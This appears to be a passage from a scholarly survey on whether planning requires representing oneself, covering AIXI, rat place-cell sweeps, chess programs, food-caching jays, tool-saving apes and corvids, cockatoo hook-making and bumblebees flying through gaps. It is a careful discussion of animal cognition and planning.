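AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that planning over one's own actions logically requires representing the planner. Its formula covers every action up to the last step, and it can choose well in the lever game without any state that stands for AIXI. The counterexample holds even if an uncomputable agent isn't a real planner, because a laptop with programs A and B and the table of payments could do the same calculation and would also plan to pull right first.

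Capable physical agents may still need a self-representation. AIXI has unlimited time to calculate, and by definition nothing can interrupt it. The laptop has neither advantage. If a third lever paid 100 and then cut the laptop's power, a planner whose model included only the payments would pull it on the first turn and lose the second. This wouldn't matter over two turns, but over a thousand the planner would lose almost everything it could have earned. A programmer could prevent this by listing the lever as worth nothing, which would make the danger part of the task. A laptop that had to discover the danger for itself would need some information about what keeps it running.

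## Rats at a choice point: whether simulating a route requires a self

A rat that reaches a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks down each path before choosing. Brain recordings at these forks show activity that seems to run along the paths ahead while the rat stays where it is. Hills and Butterfill (2015), in *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness*, argue that an animal able to plan this way must have a primitive self, since it would otherwise confuse what it has imagined with what has happened. AIXI could plan without representing itself partly because nothing in its world could interrupt it. A rat has a body that gets hungry and can get hurt, so it is a harder case for the view that planners don't need to represent themselves.

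### What happens during the pause

Psychologists call this pausing and looking *vicarious trial and error*. Edward Tolman thought the rat was sampling the outcome of each option without visiting it. According to *The hippocampus and exploration* (2012), he described three phases. A rat new to a task picks paths at random and doesn't pause. Later it pauses often at the fork while its choices improve. Once it nearly always chooses correctly, it stops pausing. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* (2022) describes an experiment in which pausing appeared when the experimenters moved the reward to the other arm of the maze. The timing suggests deliberation, because a rat has little to compare before it knows the options or after it has settled on one.

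The neural evidence comes from *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the animal is at a particular location. Researchers record many of them while a rat runs and note where each one fires. They can then take a brief stretch of activity and find the location that fits it best. This *decoding* resembles reading a network's activations with a probe, and most of the time it gives the rat's actual location.

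Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, decoded location from the activity of cells in one part of the hippocampus as rats ran mazes built from T-shaped choices. While a rat was making a decision, the decoded location swept forward from the rat's body, first down one path and then down the other. The sweeps went ahead of the rat more than behind it. As Hills and Butterfill stress, the sweeps followed one route at a time, and they became rarer as the rats gained experience, just as pausing does. In his doctoral thesis, Johnson (2008) adds that the sweeps depended on the task.

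Hills and Butterfill use an experiment by Tolman and Gleitman to show how looking ahead could help a rat. The rat first explored a T-maze with food in a light box at the end of one arm and in a dark box at the end of the other. It then received electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, it went to the light box, although nothing bad had happened to it in either arm. One explanation is that it looked ahead to the dark box, recalled the shocks and turned the other way.

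### Sequences that lead to the goal

A sweep down both paths does little to predict which one the rat will take. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) therefore looked for sequences that predict behaviour. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a two-metre square arena with 36 wells. Each rat alternated between finding chocolate in an unknown well and returning to a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next day. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unknown well was different each time, so every trip home was a new combination of start and goal for the rat.

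The team recorded up to 250 neurons at a time and decoded brief bursts of activity that occurred while the rats were standing still. They found 2,028 bursts that traced a path across the arena, between 40 centimetres and two metres long, in about a tenth of a second on average. When a rat was away from home, these paths ended at the home well more often than at any other well. The paths also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This match held in the first 19 trials and on trips to places other than home, and the direction the rat was facing didn't account for it.

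This is good evidence that the bursts carry information about a coming route, but not that the rat uses them to choose it. In neural network terms, Pfeiffer and Foster did the equivalent of probing, and did it very well, but they did not do the equivalent of patching. They cite experiments in which other researchers interrupted such bursts and impaired some kinds of memory. Those experiments are like erasing a layer's activations, which shows that the layer matters but not what it contributes. A closer equivalent of patching would be to make a burst represent a route to a different well and see whether the rat went there.

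Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately in a task where the rewarded location kept changing. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus. Rats may therefore need the hippocampus for some kinds of route planning but not others.

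A sequence that leads to a goal also needn't come from simulated walking. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* (2017) describes a model that produces such sequences, including new routes over familiar ground, from a memory of the goal and the network's own dynamics. The model stores no individual routes and has no signal that stands in for the animal's movement.

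### Sweeps into places no rat has visited

Pfeiffer and Foster's bursts occur while a rat stands still. In a moving rat, hippocampal activity follows the *theta rhythm*, which repeats about eight times a second, and the position decoded from that activity can sweep ahead of the rat once per cycle. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that successive cycles alternated between representing two upcoming paths in a maze. This looks like a very fast comparison of options, and according to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the switching grew stronger as the rats approached the fork but didn't appear to directly control which path they took.

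Later recordings suggest a simpler explanation. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of cells at a time as 16 rats foraged in an open box. Most of the cells were in or near the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. In a typical theta cycle, the position decoded from the cells' activity moved straight outwards from the rat for about 22 centimetres, about 24 degrees to one side of its head direction. On the next cycle, it moved outwards on the other side. The sweeps alternated fully in 80% of runs of three, compared with 61% when the team shuffled the directions.

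These sweeps didn't depend on having a choice to make. They occurred on a straight track, in darkness and during REM sleep, and they extended past walls and the edges of raised tracks into places the rat had never been. Vollan and colleagues also simulated an agent that aimed each sweep where its earlier sweeps had covered least, and it too alternated between left and right, so the pattern may be an efficient way to look around. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025) derives the pattern from a simpler cause, the drop in neurons' responses just after they have been active.

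The apparent choice between two arms could come from the decoding. A decoder built only from places the rat has visited must report one of those places. If a sweep near the fork points left, off the maze, the closest place it can report is the left arm. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, simulated sweeps that ignored the shape of a T-maze, and the decoder still reported alternation between its arms. In recordings from a real rat in an M-shaped maze, they found the alternation at the fork, but also on return trips, when only one turn was correct, and at corners with only one way to go. Matching activity in the entorhinal region preceded the hippocampal activity by roughly 30 to 40 milliseconds.

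That analysis used a single rat, and fixed alternation can't easily explain other experiments Nakano and colleagues cite, in which sweeps leaned towards goals, or represented distant places depending on the task's rules and rewards. They propose an F-shaped maze, with both choice arms on the same side of the stem. If the sweeps still alternated between the two arms, a fixed left–right scan couldn't be the cause.

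The sweeps that Johnson and Redish saw in pausing rats may partly reflect where the head was pointing. *Observing rat brains as they look to the future* (Bownds, 2007) describes a figure in which the neurons for a position fire as the rat looks towards it. A rat at a fork points its head down each path in turn, so a scan of whatever lies ahead of the head would follow the same sequence. Such scans would also become rarer once the rat stopped pausing. This remains a guess, because Vollan and colleagues analysed sweeps in awake rats only while the animals were moving.

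The bursts in resting rats are better evidence of planning than the theta sweeps. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) supports this. According to its title, goals appeared in ripples, the kind of burst Pfeiffer and Foster studied, without goal-directed theta sequences. But even if the sweeps are only scans, they raise the problem that Hills and Butterfill start from. When a sweep runs past a wall, cells for a place beyond the wall become active, and the rat needs to avoid falsely remembering that it went there.

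### From imagined eating to a primitive self

Hills and Butterfill discuss what they call *embodied prospective foraging*, in which an animal searches its memory using much the same processes it would use to search on the ground. Each simulated trip is a coherent series of points of view, such as those at the fork, in the corridor and at the food. The animal compares whole trips, because a mixture of pieces from different routes wouldn't correspond to anything it could do.

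Suppose a hungry rat is choosing between strawberries in the left arm and grain in the right. It could simulate a trip by blocking its muscles and senses and letting everything else run as usual. Hills and Butterfill call this the *naive inhibition model*. The rat would need no new abilities, and they accept that the model could produce the recorded sequences. But everything that normally follows from eating strawberries would also follow from imagining it. The rat would end the simulation believing that the strawberries were gone and that it was standing at the end of the left arm. It would also feel full without having eaten. These errors would soon leave it worse off than a rat that never looked ahead.

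So the animal must treat simulated outcomes differently from actual ones when it updates its beliefs and its record of its needs. Hills and Butterfill sketch one way to do this. The animal first copies its current state, or at least marks a separation between the actual animal and the simulated one. It then runs the simulation and assigns whatever happens to the copy. Finally it merges the two, keeping only some of the results. The rat should keep the information that strawberries are available on the left, but drop the information that somebody has eaten them.

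They admit that they don't know what the merge should return. A single number for how good each route is would leave the animal unprepared for, say, the kind of predator it might meet on that route. Returning everything would mean handing back the whole simulation.

Hills and Butterfill call each simulated sequence a *q-self*, because it is a query about a possible future. They call the sequence the animal treats as actual the *p-self*, or primal self. In the last step of their argument, they claim that distinguishing the actual sequence from the others "just is distinguishing the self from things that are not the self".

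This self is modest. It exists only while there are simulations to distinguish it from, and the animal needn't represent its p-self on one occasion as the same as its p-self on another. It requires no sense of having a life, no concept of time and no understanding of other minds. Hills and Butterfill say that a robot could have one, whatever mechanism it used to make the distinction. A press release about their work, *Self-awareness not unique to mankind* (2015), calls the p-self a form of self-awareness, whereas Hills and Butterfill call it a precursor and say their account will stop far short of human self-awareness.

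People sometimes remember imagined events as real, which supports the claim that brains have to distinguish the imagined from the actual. Hills and Butterfill take such mistakes as a sign of how important this distinction is. They also point out that damage to the hippocampus impairs both imagining the future and the sense of self. This is weaker support, because such damage also affects memory and could harm each ability separately.

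### A chess program that copies the board

The argument is convincing up to the point where the animal has to keep simulated and actual events apart. The final step, from there to a self, can be tested on a chess program. (Hills and Butterfill don't discuss one, and the comparison is this reference's own.)

Suppose the program is evaluating the capture of a knight with its rook. It copies the board, makes the capture on the copy, and finds that a pawn can take the rook. By the usual count, a rook is worth five pawns and a knight three, so the program scores the capture as a loss of two. It keeps the score, deletes the copy, and tries another move.

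If the programmer had forgotten to make the copy, the program would have made the capture on its only record of the game. That record would then show the knight as gone and the rook as lost, and the program's next move might be illegal. The naive inhibition model fails in the same way. The working program avoids this by copying, simulating and merging, and it treats one position as actual and the others as hypothetical.

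Either this program has a p-self, or separating the simulated from the actual is not enough to have one. If it does have one, that p-self does not represent the planner, because the position the program treats as actual records a game. That record stays the same if somebody moves the program to a slower computer or replaces it with a weaker version, and any mistake in it is about where the pieces are. The p-self therefore fails the first and third questions asked of every case here.

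Some programs don't keep a separate copy of the board. They make a move on their only board, examine what follows, and then take the move back. Nothing on the board marks the position as imaginary during the search. The program restores the actual position by undoing its moves in reverse order. A planner can thus keep actual and imagined positions apart without any element that stands for what is actual, let alone for the planner itself.

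Hills and Butterfill concede that an animal would need a p-self even if its internal search were entirely symbolic, as long as the search could alter its record of the current state. A chess program meets that condition, so they could not exclude it by objecting that it has no point of view, whereas a rat recalls the corridor as it looks from inside.

The argument also has an internal difficulty. A simulated trip down the left arm is something the rat might do, and Hills and Butterfill describe each q-self as an interval of a possible future life. The actual and simulated sequences are then all about the same rat. The rat has to separate what is happening to it from what might happen to it, which is a different task from separating itself from other things.

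### Whether needs and survival make the difference

The best reply is that the rat has more at stake than a chess program does. As Hills and Butterfill put it, actually eating is linked to the animal's survival in a way that simulated eating isn't. A chess program goes on running whether it wins or loses, so nothing comparable depends on which board it treats as actual.

That is a real difference, but a link to survival is not a representation. Food keeps a rat alive whether or not any state in the rat stands for the rat. Inferring self-representation from a link to survival would be an example of what Cappelen and Dever call overrepresentation.

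The reply works better as a point about what the animal copies. Consider an electric van with enough charge for 40 kilometres. Its program simulates a 25-kilometre trip, which would leave enough charge for 15. If the program replaced its record of the actual charge with the simulated figure, the van would divert to a charger it didn't need. Assuming that the van and program are one system, the record of the actual charge is a self-representation, because it changes with the state of the van, affects the route, and could be wrong if a sensor were faulty.

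However, the van's stored figure for its charge would be a self-representation even if the van never simulated anything and just drove to a charger when the figure dropped below 10. A dispatcher's program on a distant server might simulate trips for forty vans. It would have to keep their real charges apart from the simulated ones, but none of those charges would be its own. The van's figure is a self-representation because it concerns the planner, and keeping it apart from simulated values only protects it from being confused with them.

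The reply therefore makes it more plausible that rats represent themselves, without rescuing the claim that simulation produces the self. If a planner already represents its own needs and also simulates how they would change, it has to keep the true version safe. Whether rats do the second part is unclear. The recordings mostly concern location. Hills and Butterfill cite evidence that sweeps end with activity in brain areas that respond to reward, which suggests that a rat may anticipate how good the food is. But a rat can anticipate that without simulating being full, and then there would be no false fullness to guard against. (Experiments on planning for later needs bear on this more directly.)

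The place-cell record of a rat's location is a candidate for self-representation that does pass the three questions. A rat can be in different places while the maze and the food stay the same, and its place cells respond to the difference. Pfeiffer and Foster found that place-cell sequences tend to start from the rat's current location, so the record presumably affects any plan based on them. The record could also be wrong, for instance if somebody moved the rat in the dark. It is like the label "R" on the map of Cappelen and Dever's robot, and it would be there even if the rat never planned.

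The same place cells fire when a rat is at a corner and when a sweep reaches that corner, so the difference between the two must be marked by something else, possibly timing. In moving rats, the decoded position is closest to the true one early in each theta cycle and runs ahead later, as Nakano and colleagues confirmed in the rat they analysed. Other brain regions could process early activity as the rat's current position and late activity as what lies ahead. If so, the rat would have the distinction that Hills and Butterfill require, through a regular pattern of timing in which no part represents the rat.

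### Place cells for other animals

Two studies published together in 2018 show that an animal's hippocampus tracks the positions of other animals too. If a rat's hippocampus tracked only the rat's own position, it wouldn't need to mark whose position that was, just as Perry's Z-landers don't need to say where it is raining.

Danjo, Toyoizumi and Fujisawa, in *Spatial representations of self and other in the hippocampus*, had one rat watch another run through a T-maze. The observer had to use the other rat's route to get a reward. Cells in the observer's hippocampus carried information about both animals' positions, and some fired at the same locations for either animal. In *Social place-cells in the bat hippocampus*, Omer and colleagues had a bat watch another bat's flight and then imitate it. Some of the observer's neurons encoded the other bat's position, and about half of these also encoded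 the observer's own position when it flew.

A cell that fires for whichever rat is at the corner doesn't indicate which rat is there, but the whole population can, because other cells respond to only one of the animals. This is closer to a distinction between self and other than anything in the theta sweeps. It also differs from the distinction in Hills and Butterfill's argument, as the four combinations show.

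| | The rat itself | Another rat |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | It runs to the corner | It watches the other rat run to the corner |
| Simulated | It considers running to the corner | It expects the other rat to run there |

Hills and Butterfill's animal has to distinguish actual routes from simulated ones. A self-representation that marks whose route it is would have to distinguish the animal's own routes from another's, and an animal could make either distinction without the other. The chess program distinguishes only actual moves from simulated ones.

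The 2018 results don't establish that the map contains a marker for "self". Cells that follow only the observer might get their information from its own movements, and cells that follow the other animal might get theirs from vision. Each signal would then concern the right animal because of its wiring, just as a joint-angle sensor always measures its own robot's arm. The "other" cells might also follow any moving thing that helps to predict a reward. Omer and colleagues partly addressed this by moving inanimate objects along the route. Some neurons tracked the objects too, but not in the way they tracked the bat. Omer's team also found that the activity tracking the other bat didn't reflect the observer's planning of its own flight.

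Both studies recorded neurons without altering what they represented, so they can't show whether the observer's choice depended on the difference between the two kinds of cell. A further experiment could examine the simulated row of the table by having a rat plan its own run down the left arm on some trials and predict another rat's run down the same arm on others. If the forward sequences were identical, they would represent the route but not who was to take it. If they differed, researchers could try to impose the "own run" pattern while the rat was waiting for the other one to move. If the rat then set off down the arm itself, it would be using the difference to tell its own plans from its predictions about others.

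## Jays, apes, crows and bumblebees: planning around one's own needs and body

A rat's place cells record where the rat is, but an animal's plans may depend on other facts about it. Western scrub-jays seem to store food they don't want now but will want at breakfast. Bumblebees turn sideways to fly through gaps narrower than about twice their wingspan. If a jay represents its own later hunger, or a bee represents its own width, it plans with information about itself. But the jay may only have learned where storing food is useful, and the bee may only see which gaps it can get through.

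### Hunger the animal doesn't feel yet

In 1985, the psychologists Doris Bischof-Köhler and Norbert Bischof proposed that only humans can act for a need they don't currently have. Hoarding for the winter doesn't refute this *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*. *The evolution of foresight* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 2007) points out that an animal may hoard by instinct before it has ever lived through a winter, and that young scrub-jays hide all kinds of objects well before they start retrieving them. In a proper test, experimenters would make sure that an animal isn't thirsty, then let it secure a drink for a situation that will make it thirsty.

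The hypothesis matters here because current hunger can guide a rat planning a route to food, but not an animal that is full when it stores food for the next morning. That animal needs something else to guide it, and an obvious candidate is a state that represents its own later hunger.

In 2007, Raby and colleagues let scrub-jays learn that one compartment of their cage had breakfast in the morning and another had none. When the birds could store nuts in either compartment one evening, they put about three times as many in the one without breakfast. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment, in which one compartment offered peanuts for breakfast and the other offered kibble. The jays tended to store each food in the compartment that didn't offer it for breakfast.

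A jay could behave the same way by following a simpler rule of storing each food where it has been scarce. It could use a fact about a compartment, such as "there's never any breakfast here", without representing anything about itself. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021) compared such a rule with the hypothesis that jays recall what happened where and when, and plan from that. In two experiments the birds' behaviour fitted neither hypothesis, as they spread their food roughly evenly. Eurasian jays are a related species, but in earlier studies they had stored food according to later availability, so the result makes those studies look less secure.

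Also in 2007, Correia and colleagues changed the birds' appetites instead of the places. Jays that have just eaten a lot of one food temporarily want less of it, an effect called *specific satiety*. All the jays ate their fill of one food before storing. Before they recovered their stores, some filled up on the same food again and others on a different one. With nuts and kibble, the design looks like this:

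| Group | Full of, when storing | Full of, when recovering | Food wanted at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | nuts | nuts | kibble |
| Different | nuts | kibble | nuts |

Both groups wanted kibble while storing, and at first they mostly stored it. After recovering their stores once, the birds in the second group stored relatively more of the food they would want later. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the jays still didn't prefer to store that food. If so, the birds' current appetite had less influence on what they stored, but this falls short of planning for a later appetite.

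Learning could also explain the shift. When a jay is full of kibble, recovering nuts is more rewarding than recovering more kibble, and this could strengthen its habit of storing nuts. Clayton, who had worked on both of the 2007 studies, later helped build a computational model with hunger levels, a memory for stored food and storing habits that change with reward (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023). The model reproduced the results of 28 experiments on food-storing birds without simulating the future.

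Defenders of planning can point out that the jays in Raby's first experiment had not yet been rewarded for storing food in either compartment. That rules out a simple habit, but the birds could have come to associate the compartment without breakfast with hunger, and stored more there as a result. Brea and colleagues' model shows that results of this kind can't by themselves establish that a bird represents its future hunger, though it doesn't prove that jays rely on such associations.

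### Tools saved for later

Food-storing birds may have evolved special ways of learning about stored food, so researchers have also looked for planning with tools. *Three Levels of Consciousness* (Wechsler, 2019) describes the psychologist Endel Tulving's "spoon test", in which the subject has to anticipate needing a spoon for chocolate pudding and get one in advance.

Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave bonobos and orangutans a version of this test. The apes first learned to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and offered two suitable and six unsuitable tools, which the apes could carry into a waiting room. An hour later, the apes could return and use any tool they brought back. On average, they took a suitable tool out and brought it back in 7 of 16 trials, and one orangutan did so in 15. An ape that took one tool at random and always brought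 it back would have succeeded in 4 trials. The best orangutan and the best bonobo also did better than chance when they had to wait overnight.

But the suitable tools stayed the same throughout, so the apes may simply have learned to value objects that had led to grapes. Mulcahy and Call tried to rule this out with a control in which apes got a grape for bringing back the right tool but had no chance to use it, and these apes did worse. Suddendorf and Corballis weren't persuaded, because the control used four new apes. Two of them never brought the tool back, so they never found out that it earned a grape, and the other two did exactly as well as two of the apes in the original experiment.

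Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) reported similar behaviour in five ravens, which selected a tool, or a token they could exchange for food, up to 17 hours before they could use it. Lind (2018) simulated an associative learner on planning tasks used with apes and ravens, and the simulation reproduced the main results. For such a learner, an object that has repeatedly led to food becomes rewarding in itself, so the learner will choose the tool over objects that never led to food, even if it has no expectation about what comes next.

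One way to answer Lind is to change which tool is correct from trial to trial. Latham, Miller and Pedersen, in *Mental time travel in animals* (2024), describe an experiment by Boeckle and colleagues with New Caledonian crows. A crow saw one of three apparatuses baited with meat and then moved to another compartment. Five minutes later, it had to choose between three tools and a piece of apple, and ten minutes after that it could take its choice to the apparatus. All the crows that had passed the training succeeded. A general preference for one tool wouldn't have been enough. But a crow could succeed by remembering which apparatus it had seen and picking the tool that went with it, without imagining itself using the tool.

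The tool studies also don't refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Suddendorf and Corballis note that Mulcahy and Call's apes probably wanted grapes throughout. The apes lacked access to the apparatus, and planning for future access is different from planning for a future desire.

### Whether a later need is a fact about the planner

An animal's present hunger, like a van's record of its own charge, passes the three questions fairly easily. It can vary while the food and the surroundings stay the same, and it changes what the animal sets out to do. It can also be wrong, at least if its function is to track how much energy the animal needs. A stomach full of something bulky but not nourishing would make the animal feel full when it was short of energy.

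Correia's experiment comes close to testing directly whether the birds have a state that varies with their later hunger and affects their plan. Both groups have the same foods and are equally full when they store, but they will want different foods at recovery. Their storing differs accordingly, so they seem to have such a state.

It is harder to say what that state would be wrong about. Suppose the experimenters switch the feeding schedule without warning, and a jay stores nuts for a morning when it turns out to have already eaten its fill of them. The jay was wrong about itself if it had predicted its appetite, but wrong about the benefit of storing nuts if it had only learned that storing them is rewarded. It would store the same nuts in either case, so the mistake doesn't show which of the two it was wrong about.

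A jay that predicts its appetite should be able to use the prediction in a situation where it has never stored anything. Experimenters could teach a jay, while it has no chance to store food, that a blue light in the evening means a large helping of kibble in the morning. They could then show the light on the first evening when the jay can store food. A bird that predicted being full of kibble should store nuts that same evening, whereas a bird that only repeated storing choices that had been rewarded would have no past reward to guide it. Experimenters could then give the same bird an evening signal that it will be thirsty and make moist fruit available. Suddendorf and Corballis similarly argue that transfer to new situations and different needs would make the strongest case.

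Even a jay that passed might represent only that nuts will be good tomorrow, and not represent the bird that will want them. Perry's Z-landers left out their country because they only dealt with their own weather, but a jay may have to deal with more than one bird's appetite. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies in California scrub-jays* reports that what a watching bird currently wants affects how jays protect their stores. Jays are less inclined to steal a food they have just eaten their fill of, so a watched jay is less likely to be robbed if it stores the food the watcher is full of. If a jay uses information about the watcher's appetite as well as its own, it has to keep the two apart, just as Anderson and Perlis's rescue robots had to keep track of which of them the train was about to hit. Experiments with a watching bird are therefore a better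 place to look for a marker of whose need is represented than experiments with one bird.

### Pre-living tomorrow

Many psychologists describe planning for later needs as a form of *mental time travel*, a term that Suddendorf and Corballis coined for projecting oneself into the past to relive events, or into the future to "pre-live" them. They distinguish it from knowing facts about the future, since one can know that the sun will set this evening without imagining the light fading. They connect reliving the past to what Tulving called *autonoetic*, or self-knowing, consciousness, the experience of remembering an event as something that happened to oneself. Tulving thought the connection to a self was unavoidable, a view he put as "No traveler, no traveling" (quoted by Wechsler).

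Some evidence suggests that remembering the past and imagining the future rely on shared mechanisms. Suddendorf and Corballis cite people with amnesia who can't answer simple questions about yesterday or say what might happen tomorrow. Children learn to answer both kinds of question at around four. But Suddendorf and Corballis also mention a patient, K.C., who can't recall a single event from his life yet still knows how to play chess. Chess players choose moves by thinking about later ones. So a person who has lost mental time travel may still be able to plan as a chess program does, although knowing how to play doesn't show how far ahead K.C. looked.

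Even if Tulving is right that mental time travel requires a self, an animal could prepare for the morning from general knowledge of what mornings are like. This makes it hard to argue from planning to a self by way of mental time travel. Suddendorf and Corballis wrote in 2007 that no animal study had ruled out explanations of this kind, but also that nobody could yet conclude that animals lack mental time travel.

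The dispute is partly about what counts as representing the future. Latham and colleagues distinguish four ways of representing when something happens, which are easy to illustrate with a jay's breakfast:

- how far it is from the present, such as twelve hours away
- where it comes in relation to other events, such as after the lights go out and before the keeper arrives
- its place on a timeline, such as seven o'clock on Tuesday
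- simply that it is in the future

An animal could have one of these without the others. Someone might know the dates and order of three events but not today's date, and so not know how soon any of them is. Latham and colleagues favour a liberal view, on which any of the four can be enough for mental time travel if the animal has the other abilities required. This view might fit the jays. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (2014), they stored food no differently whether they would have to wait 1, 25 or 49 hours to recover it. They may not represent the delay at all, though the study doesn't rule out that they represent it and don't care.

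None of the four ways includes an element that represents the animal. "Twelve hours away" depends on when the jay has the thought, just as the distance to a wall depends on where a robot is standing, and the robot's case involved only implicit self-relativity. An animal could therefore use all four ways without representing whose breakfast it is.

In *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999) bring in the self at an earlier stage. They distinguish *cued* representations, which are of things present in the situation, from *detached* ones, which an animal can have when the thing is absent. A chicken that sees a hawk's silhouette has a cued representation of a hawk. A chimpanzee that leaves a termite hill to break off a twig has a detached representation of the stick it is going to make. Planning requires detached representations of the goal and the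 actions. A cued representation of the need is enough if the need is present, but a future need requires a detached one. In 1999 they saw no evidence that any non-human animal had detached representations of its future needs.

They also distinguish two kinds of self-awareness. A rat with a map of a maze has to represent its present location on the map to know where its route starts. This is *indexical self-awareness*, and they hold that all planning and action require it. *Detached self-awareness* is the ability to think of oneself apart from one's present situation, for example as someone who might lose her job. Planning rarely requires an agent to see itself as one object among others, but planning for a team may, as when a football side prepares for a match.

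The scheme is useful because it separates needs from locations, and the team case matches the chess partners S and W. But "indexical self-awareness" is too broad. Brinck and Gärdenfors count having a point of view as a minimal form of representing oneself, and a point of view can consist entirely of information about other things, arranged around the animal. The plain route-finder's "left, left, right" has such a point of view. Their rat is a better example of self-representation because its place cells record its own position, and that record passes the test set by the three questions. The requirement they state for all planning is true of the rat on its map but not of AlphaZero, which starts every search from a board position but isn't itself on the board.

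### Hegarty's argument from bent hooks

In *Practically Rational Animals*, Hegarty (2025) uses the example of birds that bend a straight piece of material into a hook to get at food. He argues that if animals reason their way to new solutions as individuals, they are probably self-conscious. By this he means that they have a *nonconceptual self-representation*, one that doesn't require a concept such as "I". His argument has four steps.

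1. To invent a hook, a bird has to represent something that doesn't exist yet and combine it with its goal.
2. Something must explain why the bird combines the two. Either selection built the connection, through evolution or social processes for instance, or the bird makes it in its own thinking.
3. For some inventions, explanations by selection fall short.
4. When a bird makes the connection in its own thinking, the best explanation is that it represents itself, much as Perry's shopper needed "I" to connect the torn sack with his own cart.

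Hegarty (2026) strengthened the third step in a later paper, *Cocka-Tooling Around*, by turning from New Caledonian crows to Goffin's cockatoos. The crows aren't an ideal case, because they make tools in the wild and, as Suddendorf and Corballis note, seem to inherit a disposition to use them. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* explains why the cockatoos are a better example. Its team recorded the wild birds more than 1,800 times without finding any habit of using tools, and they nest in existing tree holes, so they don't practise bending twigs into nests. *Goffin's cockatoos make the same tool type from different materials* adds that research into their tools began with a captive male called Figaro, who cut splinters out of larch wood and raked in food with them.

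The birds may not work out their solutions in thought. *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* attributes the success of Goffin's cockatoos on a problem with five successive steps largely to intense exploration combined with learning. It adds that even extraordinary inventions don't prove that high-level mental faculties are involved. A bird that often handles wire may bend it by accident, see that the bent end catches on things, and build on that discovery.

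The fourth step is the weakest, though, and it would be weak even if a cockatoo worked out the whole hook in advance. A planner can combine what is possible, what is actual and a goal without representing itself. The laptop with two levers did this when it compared payments it might receive with those it had already received, and the Sokoban network did it when it planned a box's route through empty squares. Neither needed anything like the shopper's "I", because neither calculation required matching anything with a name or description of the planner.

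Hegarty's cockatoo paper offers a better reason. He suggests that the bird has to keep track of its body as its own across thoughts about the present and about what is possible. This is plausible for tools, since a hook is only useful if it reaches the food from where the beak can hold it. A bird that plans a hook of the right length would need some information about its own reach.

But then the self-representation comes from including the body in the plan, not from inventing the tool. A driverless van that stores its own width uses the same number for the lane it is in and for a lane it is only considering, and it needs no marker of whose width that is. A dispatcher's program could invent new routes for forty vans without representing itself in any of them. So the argument works best for a cockatoo whose plans take account of its reach, and it would work just as well if the bird had learned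 to make the tool by copying another. To test whether a cockatoo plans this way, experimenters could slightly lengthen its reach with a light beak attachment, let it get used to the change without any tools around, and see whether the next tool it cut was shorter.

### Bumblebees in narrow gaps

Wingspan is a simpler property than reach. *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes experiments in which Sridhar Ravi and colleagues (2020) had bumblebees of different sizes fly through gaps of different widths. A bumblebee's body is about half as long as its wingspan, so it can get through a narrow gap by turning and flying sideways. Larger bees started turning at wider gaps than smaller bees. When the researchers divided each gap's width by the bee's wingspan, the results for all sizes fell on one curve, and turning began when the gap was about twice the wingspan.

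The bees also inspect narrow gaps before entering them, hovering in front and moving from side to side. They make about two passes in less than a second when the gap is nearly two wingspans wide, and about ten passes over about four seconds when it is narrower than one. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* reports that they slow down some way before the gap if it looks too narrow, so they must have a rough estimate of its width before they inspect it.

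Warren explains how the sideways movement could reveal the gap's width. A hovering bee moves sideways by rolling its body, and for small angles its sideways speed is

V = gρt

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the roll angle in radians and t is the time since the movement began. The bee can sense the roll angle through its neck, since it holds its head level. The distance to an edge of the gap is then

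d = V sin β / β̇

where β is the angle between the edge and the bee's direction of movement, and β̇ is how fast that angle changes. With a roll of 0.1 radians, a bee reaches about 0.2 metres per second after a fifth of a second. If an edge straight in front of it shifts at 2 radians per second, the edge is about 10 centimetres away. The distances and directions of the two edges give the width of the gap.

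Wingspan matters only when the bee has to turn or not turn, and it could affect that choice in at least two ways. The bee could store its wingspan and turn when the gap is less than twice that figure. Or it could store only a cut-off for gap width, which rises when the bee bumps into the edges and falls when it gets through cleanly. Bees of different sizes would then end up with different cut-offs, and the results would fall on one curve either way.

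Warren leans towards the second account. Bees often touch the edges with their legs or antennae when a gap is under two wingspans, and their wings begin to hit the edges at about one and a half, so they get plenty of feedback. He works in the tradition of the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. On this view, a bee perceives a gap as passable without measuring it, looking up its own size and comparing the two.

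His experiments with people support part of this. People judged that they could walk through a gap without turning their shoulders if it was at least 1.16 times as wide as their shoulders, or 0.29 times their eye height. Warren and a colleague then secretly raised the floor behind a screen, which made the gap look wider relative to eye height, and people's judgements shifted as the eye-height ratio predicted. For someone with an eye height of 180 centimetres and shoulders 45 centimetres wide, the narrowest passable gap is normally about 52 centimetres. If a false floor cuts the effective eye height to 160 centimetres, a gap of about 46 centimetres should look wide enough.

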